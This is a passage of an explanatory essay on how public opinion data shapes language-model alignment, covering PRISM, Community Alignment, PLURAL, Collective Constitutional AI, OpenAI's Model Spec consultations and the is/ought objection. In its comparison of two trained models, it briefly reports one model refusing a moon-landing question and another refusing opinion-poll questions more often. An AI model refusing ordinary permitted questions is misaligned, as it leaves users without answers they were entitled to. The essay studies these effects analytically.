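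Ordinary chatbots already do some of this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that long replies usually mention a few perspectives, and counts cultural adaptation and personalisation as kinds of steering. An earlier system called Modular Pluralism produced a range of views by using separate models for different communities and another model to summarise their outputs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to produce a range of views on its own.

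*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that developers need to state whether they define success by the judgements of people in general, of a country or of a smaller group. The choice affects all three forms. For instance, a model that lists the answers about care homes that Swedes find reasonable could omit one that most Indians would give.

### PRISM: asking people to rate replies

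A trainer who wants to keep the differences between people first needs data that record them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links people's ratings of chatbots to detailed information about the raters. The data, collected in late 2023, cover 1,500 participants born in 75 countries and include samples matched to the census in Britain and the United States. Participants described their values and said what they wanted from an AI, then held about six conversations each: two on any subject, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community.

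In each conversation, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's opening message. The participant rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Unlike a choice between two replies, slider ratings show how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, though one person may give an 80 to a reply that someone else likes equally but rates 60.

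The ratings varied by participant and by conversation topic. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7b ranked seven places lower in Asia. In the American sample, the most popular model was the participant's favourite in 45% of the conversations in which it appeared. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone in a population. That is plausible, but the 45% is weak evidence for it. With four replies to choose from, a model picked at random would be the favourite about 25% of the time, so 45% is a good result. People who share the same values could also disagree about which of four short replies was best written.

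A simulation from the same study supports the pluralists better. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly let a sample of participants pick one model for everybody, then calculated how well the choice suited different groups. Non-white participants did worse when 100 white Americans picked than when a representative 100 did. The American sample as a whole did at least as well with the all-white panel, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred it.

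Participants also disagreed about whether value alignment matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 on average. They rated the importance of an AI being aligned with their values at 54 on average, with answers spread widely on both sides. Many people apparently want a chatbot to be accurate but don't much care whether it shares their values.

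PRISM is less international than a reader might expect from its 75 countries. All participants spoke English and worked through an online research platform. Agarwal and colleagues count nine people from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

### Why similar replies hide disagreement

Recruiting a wider range of participants is not enough if the replies they choose between all take the same side, as in the earlier bonus pool example. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the paper that introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a model gives a secular reply 95% of the time. Four independently sampled replies will all be secular in about 81% of cases (0.95⁴), and in those cases a religious annotator cannot show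 what she wanted.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured how common this problem is by comparing the preferences of 15,000 people with the replies of 21 models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20 of them. Participants chose among four replies to each prompt. One was an ordinary reply from the model Llama-3.3-70B, and the researchers had selected the other three. Two of those three leaned in opposite directions on some value, and the third was balanced.

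Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which stress religion and established belief, to secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first. Each choice scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and a participant's position was the average of these scores.

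In every country, participants' positions were spread across both dimensions and were most concentrated near the balanced point. When the models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their positions were in the corner for secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants had positions within the models' range. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

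The comparison probably exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. Each participant answered 20 prompts, only about seven on each dimension, so someone who chose at random could easily land some way from the middle. Each model's position was an average over all the prompts, so chance affected it much less. But chance cannot explain why 21 models from different companies all leaned the same way.

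The models could write traditional replies if asked, but seldom did so by default. Raising the randomness of their word choice did not reliably help, since a model can phrase the same secular advice in many ways. The researchers instead used *negatively correlated sampling*, in which having one kind of reply in a set makes another of that kind less likely. They did this by prompting one model to write four replies at once, representing diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

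They then tested whether the extra variety helps training. Using the opening messages from PRISM, they built three datasets: one with replies sampled independently from a single model, one with PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and one with negatively correlated replies, made by asking a single model for four different answers. Another AI model acted as an annotator with a fixed preference, such as always choosing the more traditional reply. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two datasets beat their versions from before fine-tuning on the chosen value little more often than chance, while those fine-tuned on the negatively correlated replies won about 70% to 90% of the time. The experiment shows that the method makes a fixed preference learnable, but not how well a model would learn the more mixed preferences of a real annotator.

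Real people made the choices in the Community Alignment dataset itself, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Each comparison was among four replies, one ordinary and three written to differ. Annotators explained their choice in their own words in 44% of the comparisons. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers have more data for modeling individuals.

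### PLURAL: turning a survey into advice

Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so a developer cannot easily repeat the exercise in 90 countries. Governments and companies have built models for particular languages, such as Nanda for Hindi and Jais for Arabic, but the PLURAL team found in earlier work that such regional models still tend to reflect American values. PLURAL therefore draws on the joint European and World Values file, for which survey teams have already interviewed 156,658 people. Agarwal and colleagues chose 20 countries to represent different cultural regions and sampled 100 respondents from each, matched to the national population on sex, age and education.

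One of the examples they print comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties who has a lower secondary education and lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. They don't print her survey answer. The surveys ask people whether they have joined, might join or would never join various kinds of protest, including strikes, and she presumably said that she would never strike. The pipeline turns her answer into training data as follows:

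1. The first prompt tells a language model to invent specific situations in which she might ask an AI for advice, to use her personal details, and to take sides instead of sounding neutral. The model writes five situations at once, each with a preferred and a dispreferred reply.
2. In one of these situations, a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred reply tells her not to join. The dispreferred reply tells her that the danger is real and that workers are stronger together.
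3. A second prompt tells a model to maintain each position and argue for it convincingly. The preferred reply grows into several paragraphs about dismissal, family finances, stress and the advantages of complaining to a safety agency.
4. The finished pair goes into the training set for direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Five triplets per respondent for each of 41 question groups would give 410,000 triplets across 2,000 respondents, fewer than the roughly 500,000 the paper reports.

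If this reconstruction is right, the woman told an interviewer what she would do herself, not what to tell a frightened colleague after two accidents. Someone who would never strike might still want the colleague to hear both sides. The language model supplied the accidents, the arguments and the confident tone. The instruction to take sides also removes differences in how strongly respondents feel, since a mild opinion produces the same kind of forceful advice as a strong one. Agarwal and colleagues read 50 triplets and found that 98% were faithful to the respondent's answers, but they checked only the direction of each answer, not its strength. They also found occasional invented details that did not fit, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

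Selecting the questions also involves judgement. The team calls the questions it kept "prescriptive", a category it took from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Two of the researchers sorted the 59 groups independently and agreed on 79.7% of them. They kept all 35 groups that either had called prescriptive, and added six more after discussion. Questions such as "Would you ever join a strike?" are hard to sort because they are about the respondent's own behaviour, but the answer is a clue to what she thinks people should do.

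### Does PLURAL carry the survey's values?

Agarwal and colleagues first checked whether the differences between countries remain after the rewriting. They trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries (India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe) a respondent came from. It was right 89.4% of the time with the original survey answers and 78.0% with the synthetic data, compared with 20% for random guessing. For the synthetic data, they converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the dispreferred reply's numbers from the preferred reply's. The subtraction should cancel local details that appear in both replies, such as place names.

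The 78.0% has two possible explanations. The replies may preserve what respondents said, or the language models, which were given each respondent's country, may have relied on general associations between a country such as Japan or Zimbabwe and what its people prefer. A separate experiment on India helps to decide between them. The researchers generated about 5,000 triplets with the same two steps but started from invented Indian personas instead of survey answers. They trained one model on these and another on 5,000 triplets from PLURAL. Training on the persona-based triplets reduced the model's error against Indian cultural scores by 7.0%, and training on the survey-based triplets reduced it by 18.1%. So the language models' associations with India have some effect, but the survey answers add a good deal more.

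The cultural scores in that experiment and in the main test come from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It scores each society on nine dimensions, including assertiveness, respect for hierarchy, and rewards for performance. A model answers 100 dilemmas for each dimension, another model scores the answers from 1 to 7, and the error is the average distance between the model's nine scores and the country's. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on PLURAL reduced the error for India from 1.304 to 0.943, or 27.7%, the largest reduction among the five countries. The smallest was 15.7%, for Japan. Telling the model which country the user came from, without fine-tuning it, reduced the error by at most 6.3%.

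GLOBE has different questions and respondents from the survey behind the training data, which counts in PLURAL's favour. But GLOBE surveyed middle managers, an odd group to represent a nation, and the result depends on the model. The error fell by only 6.7% and 6.0% with two Qwen models, which were tested only on Brazil. The five country versions of Llama also remained much more alike than the five countries are.

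### Typical values and endorsed values

For the last test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared replies without knowing which model had produced them, and answered the question "Which response is more typical of values commonly held in [Country]?" Each person judged ten dilemmas from a pool of 36, which the researchers chose because the two models' cultural scores differed most on them. Against the untrained model, evaluators picked the PLURAL version with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could be due to chance. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probabilities were 0.62 in India and 0.52 in Brazil.

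Agarwal and colleagues asked about typical values because their evaluators were not a representative sample. In India, for example, 53 of the 68 were men and 52 were under 30. A young man in Bangalore can report what most Indians think even if he disagrees with it. But his report is a belief about other Indians, and it could be a stereotype. One evaluator called a suggestion to keep in touch with relatives through a WhatsApp group "quintessentially Indian". The comment shows that the reply matched the evaluator's picture of Indian life, which is easier than matching the values of a varied population.

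The question also does not establish whether anyone wants such a model. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. This person could truthfully mark the PLURAL reply as more typical and still prefer the other one. The researchers also asked which reply fitted the evaluator's own values, but they did not report the answers because they considered the sample too small to estimate national values from personal ones. That is a good reason not to treat the answers as a national poll, but they could still have shown whether these 176 people liked the models trained to represent them.

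### When a correction moves the error elsewhere

PLURAL trains a separate version of a model for each country. It would take fewer resources to find the groups that one shared model represents worst and fine-tune it on their answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* and found that improving the model for some groups made it worse for others.

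They described 63 demographic groups to each model, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The model then answered a World Values Survey question as a member of each group, rating "How important is God in your life?" from 1 to 10. They collected 100 answers per group and measured the distance between the model's distribution and that of the real respondents. This distance depends on how much of one distribution has to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. It ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 1, when they are at opposite ends of the scale.

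For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five groups with the worst fit were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on the most common answers in those groups to 236 questions unrelated to religion, so that it could not memorise the right answer about God. The training took less than 15 minutes. The distance fell for all five groups, by 16.8% on average.

But for Chinese groups, the distance rose by an average of 50.2%, and the five worst-served groups were now all Chinese people aged 50 or over. Bielik had apparently learned to give higher answers for every group. That fits Americans, 39% of whom chose 10 in the survey, but not the Chinese, 52% of whom chose 1. Every prompt named the country, so a properly steerable model could have raised its answers for Americans alone. Across all 58 groups outside the training set, the average change was not statistically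 significant because gains for Slovaks offset much of the loss for the Chinese, so the average hid the harm to one group, as it did in PRISM's simulation.

The same treatment failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. The groups it represented worst were Chinese, and after training on their answers its distance from them grew by 13.9%. These results come from one question in three countries, and religion divides those countries unusually sharply, so the side effects may be milder on other subjects. But they show that a developer who corrects a model for one population has to retest it on all the others.

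Training a model on groups' answers can also compromise the groups' privacy. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned a model on regional averages from the World Values Survey. They found that an attacker with access to the model's parameters could tell with high probability which region a set of answers came from. The remedy is to replace some training answers at random. When about 2% of answers to a four-option question were replaced, the model's similarity to human opinion barely fell, from 0.843 to 0.836. When about half were replaced, which protects respondents much better, it fell to 0.748.

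### Stereotypes and local injustice

Suppose most people in a country think men should have first claim on scarce jobs, and a woman there asks a chatbot whether to apply for one. A model trained to match her country might advise her to leave the job to a man. She may not share the majority's opinion, in which case the model has stereotyped her. The advice also harms women, whom the norm already disadvantages. PLURAL contains replies of this kind because Agarwal and colleagues chose to reproduce respondents' values exactly, including the view that men have more right to jobs than women.

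Pluralists reply that a model without cultural training also favours some people's values. As the 21-model comparison showed, models by default steer users of English towards secular and individualist answers, whatever those users believe. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a model risks stereotyping if it assumes every user holds the average view of their country, but they argue that ignoring national tendencies erases real differences. They present PLURAL as a resource for studying the boundary between the two and do not recommend a default.

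To reduce stereotyping, Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining attributes, so that a model adapts to a group such as older rural women rather than to a whole nation. Smaller groups help less than one might expect. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned models on the ratings of different groups. The resulting models differed. For instance, those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. But people within each group disagreed widely about which replies were toxic, so a model tuned to "what women think" would misrepresent many women. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement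 was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives and 0.38 among both women and men.

Pluralists can better answer the objection about stereotyping when the user picks the perspective. A woman who asks for a Catholic view of a dilemma is not stereotyped when the model gives her one. The objection is just as strong, however, when a developer infers her values from her location or language, which is the simplest way to deploy a country-specific model.

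To address injustice, Sorensen and colleagues would let developers rule out some attributes and answers, and allow steering only within an acceptable range. This would deal with the advice about jobs, but someone has to set the range. A survey of the same population cannot do it, since most respondents may approve of the unjust norm. Agarwal and colleagues leave such decisions to the wider alignment community, though earlier training may already have imposed a limit in their own experiment. Their country-tuned models hardly moved towards the national scores on gender equality, and they suspect that the safety norms already built into Llama limited the change.

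## The view that public opinion should shape written principles

If a developer rules out some values, as pluralists suggest, someone has to write down which ones. AI companies already do this in their constitutions and model specifications, and some researchers want the public to help write these documents. The public would then contribute to the principles a model follows instead of supplying verdicts for it to imitate.

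One argument for written principles is that people can read and criticize them before training starts. Anyone who reads "Choose the response that is most friendly" can object that some users need to hear unwelcome facts, and can suggest a change. Delphi's mistake about genocide and jobs, by contrast, came to light only when somebody asked the model the question. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument for the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A public text lets people tell whether a surprising answer is a fault or what the company intended. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would make every decision about what to refuse, and people would have nothing definite to debate. OpenAI does not expect more capable models to remove the need for a text, because intelligence alone does not settle how to trade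 one value against another.

The case also rests on the quality of the judgements. Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Chain of Alignment* that people comparing replies sometimes choose one they like only superficially, and that careful raters mix what they want with what they predict will happen. They imagine a rater, Alice, who wants a person in a health crisis to survive and picks the reply she thinks is most likely to save him. If her medical beliefs are wrong, a model trained on her choice will work against her wish. Asking Alice what the model should achieve avoids this problem.

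Consulting people on how a chatbot should behave also avoids having to guess this from their moral opinions. Someone who thinks euthanasia is always wrong may still want the chatbot to explain both sides of the debate to a user who asks.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang and colleagues tried the whole process in 2023, in a joint project of the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the survey company's tools did not allow them to balance it by race. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter was understandable, but it excluded people whom AI will also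 affect.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They ruled "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. By removing it for a technical reason, they also excluded a question of values, whether an AI should inform on its users.

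Polis next sorted participants by how they had voted. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the directions in which people's votes differ most, and Polis used two of them to place each participant on a flat map. A clustering program then divided the map into two opinion groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, more than the 1,002 participants whom Huang and colleagues report.) The team scored each statement s by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

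GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The score can rank statements differently from a simple count of votes. If everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller group support a statement, it scores 0.70, although 89% of all participants agree with it. A statement with 85% support in one group and 86% in the other scores 0.73, with only 85% support overall. Multiplying the groups' levels of support stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it protects only minorities that the clustering program finds. If 3% of participants object to a statement for a good reason but otherwise vote like everyone else, the score hardly changes. The researchers chose not to break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect privacy, so nobody can tell from their analysis whether a principle was unpopular with older women, for example.

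The median score was 0.70. To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the agreement of more than 72% of each group. They admit that no true reference point existed. Matching the length of Anthropic's text made the two constitutions easier to compare and reduced the risk that training would fail.

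The researchers merged similar statements by hand and reworded the results as instructions for choosing between replies. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, the training method, a model writes two replies to a prompt and a language model uses one of the principles to pick the better one. These choices replace human annotators' choices in reinforcement learning.

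About half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's, which draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other published sources. The public text puts more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often describes what the model should do than what it should avoid.

To find out whether these differences mattered, the team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

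| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores turn the results of head-to-head comparisons into a rating. A gap of 22 points means that raters would prefer the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time, a difference that Huang and colleagues call only just statistically significant. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, which describes situations too vaguely to support any conclusion and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The improvement was comparatively large for disability. With only one model per constitution, some of the gap could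 be chance variation in training.

The models also answered differently. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other refused. On opinion polls, however, the public model refused more often, probably because the public had asked for impartiality. Its answers were therefore two to three percentage points less representative of Americans at every point from very conservative to very liberal, even though it followed the public's principles. This is good evidence that opinions about issues and opinions about how an AI should discuss them are different things.

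Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. They also treated every principle as equally important and gave the model no guidance on what to do when principles conflicted.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and it later formed its own "collective alignment" team. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, the product manager Teddy Lee said he did not think anyone could trust a small group always to choose well for the rest of humanity. He also gave business reasons, including that models suited to local values would sell better and that companies that followed public wishes might avoid harsher laws. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the pilot studies that followed, which involved around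 1,000 people.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported the main results. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and gave reasons, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. One of the four replies came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different opinions about the best answer.

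To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec's text. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

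The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks. As OpenAI points out, the ranker had already been trained on human preference data, so it may have favoured replies that people like whether or not the Spec called for them. Ranking the replies with the same model but without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

OpenAI tried two ways of using the disagreements to amend the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, proposed changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher cannot read responses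 from millions of people.

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted a clarification of its rules on political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). It held back changes on two other subjects, which OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) identifies as erotica and political content tailored to an audience. OpenAI worried that people could use tailored content for political persuasion on a large scale. A participant judging one reply to one user has little reason to think of that danger.

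One limit of the study that OpenAI lists is that participants judged each reply in isolation, for instance rating erotica without considering children's safety. The researchers also chose the prompts and never asked participants whether the final amendments expressed their views. They focused on preferences that most participants shared and left the disagreements for later work.

### What OpenAI has done since

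The same participants had rated criteria for a good reply, which OpenAI published in January 2026. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants saw six ready-made criteria for each prompt, rated them from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria. In one prompt, a manager who considers women too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the legal penalties and, on average, opposed helping him even if the advice stayed within the law.

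A full version of the dataset keeps all the usable criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four per prompt, which a language model and human reviewers selected for high ratings and compatibility. Some criteria in the shorter version are still in tension. When a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", one criterion is that the model should use a neutral tone and give no personal opinions. Another is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent whose religion condemns such relationships would not consider that affirmation neutral. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

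They tested the criteria by asking 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The criteria correctly predicted the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. On the replies from the original study, the full set of criteria matched the group's order for only 61% of pairs. The Model Spec Ranker's figure was 80%. If the two figures are comparable, the ranker probably did better because it relied partly on what it had already learned about preferences, or because adding up criteria is a crude way to score a reply. It is less likely that OpenAI's text describes people's preferences better than their own criteria do.

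On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* attributes the change to models now taking more consequential actions and needing good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He regretted that OpenAI had removed, apparently for stylistic reasons, a section telling the model to love humanity. Supporters of written principles would point out that people can argue about such changes only because the text is public.

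### Letting experts write the rules

Participants in the Polis consultation and OpenAI's study never discussed their views with one another. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) is one attempt to add discussion. A language model drafts a statement that members of a small group with different opinions might all accept, and redrafts it after they criticise it. Chain of Alignment instead has the public decide what a model should achieve and experts work out which behaviour would achieve it.

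Konya and colleagues tried this on three kinds of request about mental health: general information, non-urgent problems and high-risk situations. About 300 Americans first discussed what they wanted on an online platform, and GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in workshops, and about 300 other members of the public then voted on them. An objective was kept if more than 75% of voters supported it overall and more than 66% did in every group. The final sets had between 96% and 98% support overall, and at least 92% in every group the team checked, whether by age, religion, political party or another category.

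The experts then helped write 9 to 27 rules for each kind of request, and judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who thought it would help minus the share who thought it would hurt, averaged over the objectives. To score a reply, GPT-4o rates how well the reply follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to 1 (follows it), and the program takes a weighted average:

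score = Σ (weight × rating) / Σ weight

If a reply follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2, it scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 0.5. For 65 replies, the correlation between these scores and experts' assessments was 0.841, where 1 would be perfect. Konya and colleagues suggest using the scores to train models or to check models before release.

The correlation shows that a language model given the experts' rules can substitute for experts, but not that users would be better off or that the public would approve of the rules. The work is also hard to divide between experts and the public. For example, a suicidal user might beg the model not to urge him to call anyone. Whether the model should respect his wish or press him to get help depends partly on what is likely to save him, which experts know more about, and partly on how much his wishes should count, which is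 a question of values. The formula settles such conflicts by weighting every objective equally, although the voters had ranked them.

### Who chooses the questions

The organisers of each of these projects decided what people would be asked about. Huang and colleagues wrote the opening statements, OpenAI chose the prompts, and Konya and colleagues chose mental health. Hitzig and colleagues concede that ready-made criteria may have anchored participants' answers or missed concerns that mattered to participants. None of the consultations asked whether a company should build a given model, or who should be able to overrule the company. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their process leaves out decisions about organisation and governance and could distract from them.

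The organisers reply that people need something to react to. In pilots without opening statements, participants were confused and proposed things that a constitution could not cover. Polis also gives participants more control over the agenda than a survey does, since they wrote most of the 275 statements. Huang and colleagues think their 21 opening statements made little difference among so many. They are probably right about the votes, though the opening statements may have influenced what people thought to write.

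### Whether consensus principles are too vague

A rule that keeps only what both opinion groups support will favour statements that few people would oppose, such as calls for friendliness or respect. Konya and colleagues object that judging replies by a principle such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" requires further value judgements, which the model applying the principle makes instead of the public. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares this to a judge deciding a case that statutes and precedents do not settle. The judge has to rely on considerations such as justice or policy, and it then matters whose values she uses.

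In the 2024 talk for OpenAI, Kevin Feng, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave the example of a rule to consider both sides of political controversies. If a Canadian asks how the Green Party's policy on carbon emissions compares with the policies of the New Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives, the rule doesn't help because there are four sides. His team proposed collecting many such cases and using them to revise the rules.

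Principles that don't come from the public can be vague too. Mowshowitz says that few people would disagree with OpenAI's five values and that the values often conflict. He also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. But OpenAI says it wants the Spec to sharpen disagreements, and cites its rule that a model should be polite but not tell white lies, which resolves a conflict between warmth and honesty.

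Defenders can also point out that the public constitution changed how a model behaved, so its principles cannot have been empty. That is a fair reply, but people seem to agree less as principles become more precise. An earlier consultation by some of the Chain of Alignment researchers produced a policy on how a model should handle mental health, and 76% of Americans supported it, compared with at least 96% for the objectives. Konya and colleagues attribute the difference to separating goals from predictions, but it could equally be because objectives are less specific than policies. In OpenAI's study, too, people agreed most about honesty and fairness and least about what a model may write on politics and sex. Public consultation therefore gives the clearest answers on matters where a developer would have met little opposition anyway.

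### The developer's veto

OpenAI's participants could recommend changes but not make them. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, so that those at the top bind everyone and defaults at the bottom give way to users' wishes. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the higher a rule ranked, the less likely it was to accept a change to it. Staff from several departments must approve final updates. The October 2026 version did not change this. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level. The public therefore has most influence over defaults, which individual users can often change for themselves.

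A company has good reasons to keep some veto over the public's proposals. A thousand English-readers who spend an hour or two on selected prompts have no mandate from the rest of the world, and the company may know of dangers that they do not. Mass political persuasion is a plausible example. OpenAI also published its data and the proposals it rejected, so outsiders can criticise its decisions. Governments treat public hearings similarly, as advice that officials should answer but need not follow.

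Following the philosopher Iason Gabriel, Huang and colleagues suggest that people may accept principles they dislike if a fair procedure produced them. Every participant in their process had an equal vote. But the vote only decided the contents of an experimental model, after researchers had moderated the statements and set the cut-off. Equal votes gave participants no power over the organiser. OpenAI calls legitimacy an unsolved problem in its own study, because people find it hard to follow a process with so many automated steps.

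A developer could give the public real authority by promising, before a consultation, to adopt the result on certain questions within published limits, and by letting an outside body check that it has done so. Lee's talk contains an argument for doing this. He said that a free version of a chatbot is not secure if its providers can withdraw it whenever they like, so he considered control over decisions more important than access. Public influence through a consultation is similarly insecure if the company can narrow, overrule or discontinue it.

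## The view that opinion data cannot set the standard

Even if OpenAI gave up its veto and adopted whatever the public asked for, the public could still make a bad decision in a fair vote. Some philosophers and AI researchers argue more generally that no collection of opinions, however large, can by itself establish what a machine ought to do. Talat and colleagues make one version of this argument when they complain that Delphi turned opinions into verdicts. The general version starts from a remark by Hume.

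### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observed that writers on morals describe how things are and then, without explanation, start stating how they ought to be. "Most people lie" implies that lying is common, but not that it is acceptable. To reach the second conclusion, a writer needs another premise, such as "whatever most people do is acceptable", and has to defend that premise on moral grounds.

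Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, apply this point to machines. They express it as a rule about any conclusion c and the full set of premises p behind it:

Nc ∧ Gc → Np

Here Nc means that the conclusion is normative, Gc means that the premises alone support it, and Np means that at least one premise is normative. So a normative conclusion supported by its premises alone needs at least one normative premise. They call breaking this rule the naturalistic fallacy, a term from the philosopher G. E. Moore.

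For a model trained on opinions, the argument would go like this:

1. People approve of X.
2. Machines ought to have our values.
3. Therefore, the machine should do X.

A survey can supply only the first line. The second is a bridge premise, which connects the fact to the instruction and gives the argument the normative premise it needs. The dispute is therefore about whether the bridge premise is true.

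Kim and colleagues reject the premise that machines should imitate the values they observe in people. They argue that most people cheat a little, and that machines that imitated them would do harm. They also argue that the premise is self-defeating. People see both good and bad conduct and don't want to adopt all the values they observe in others, so a machine that really had our values would also be reluctant to copy everyone.

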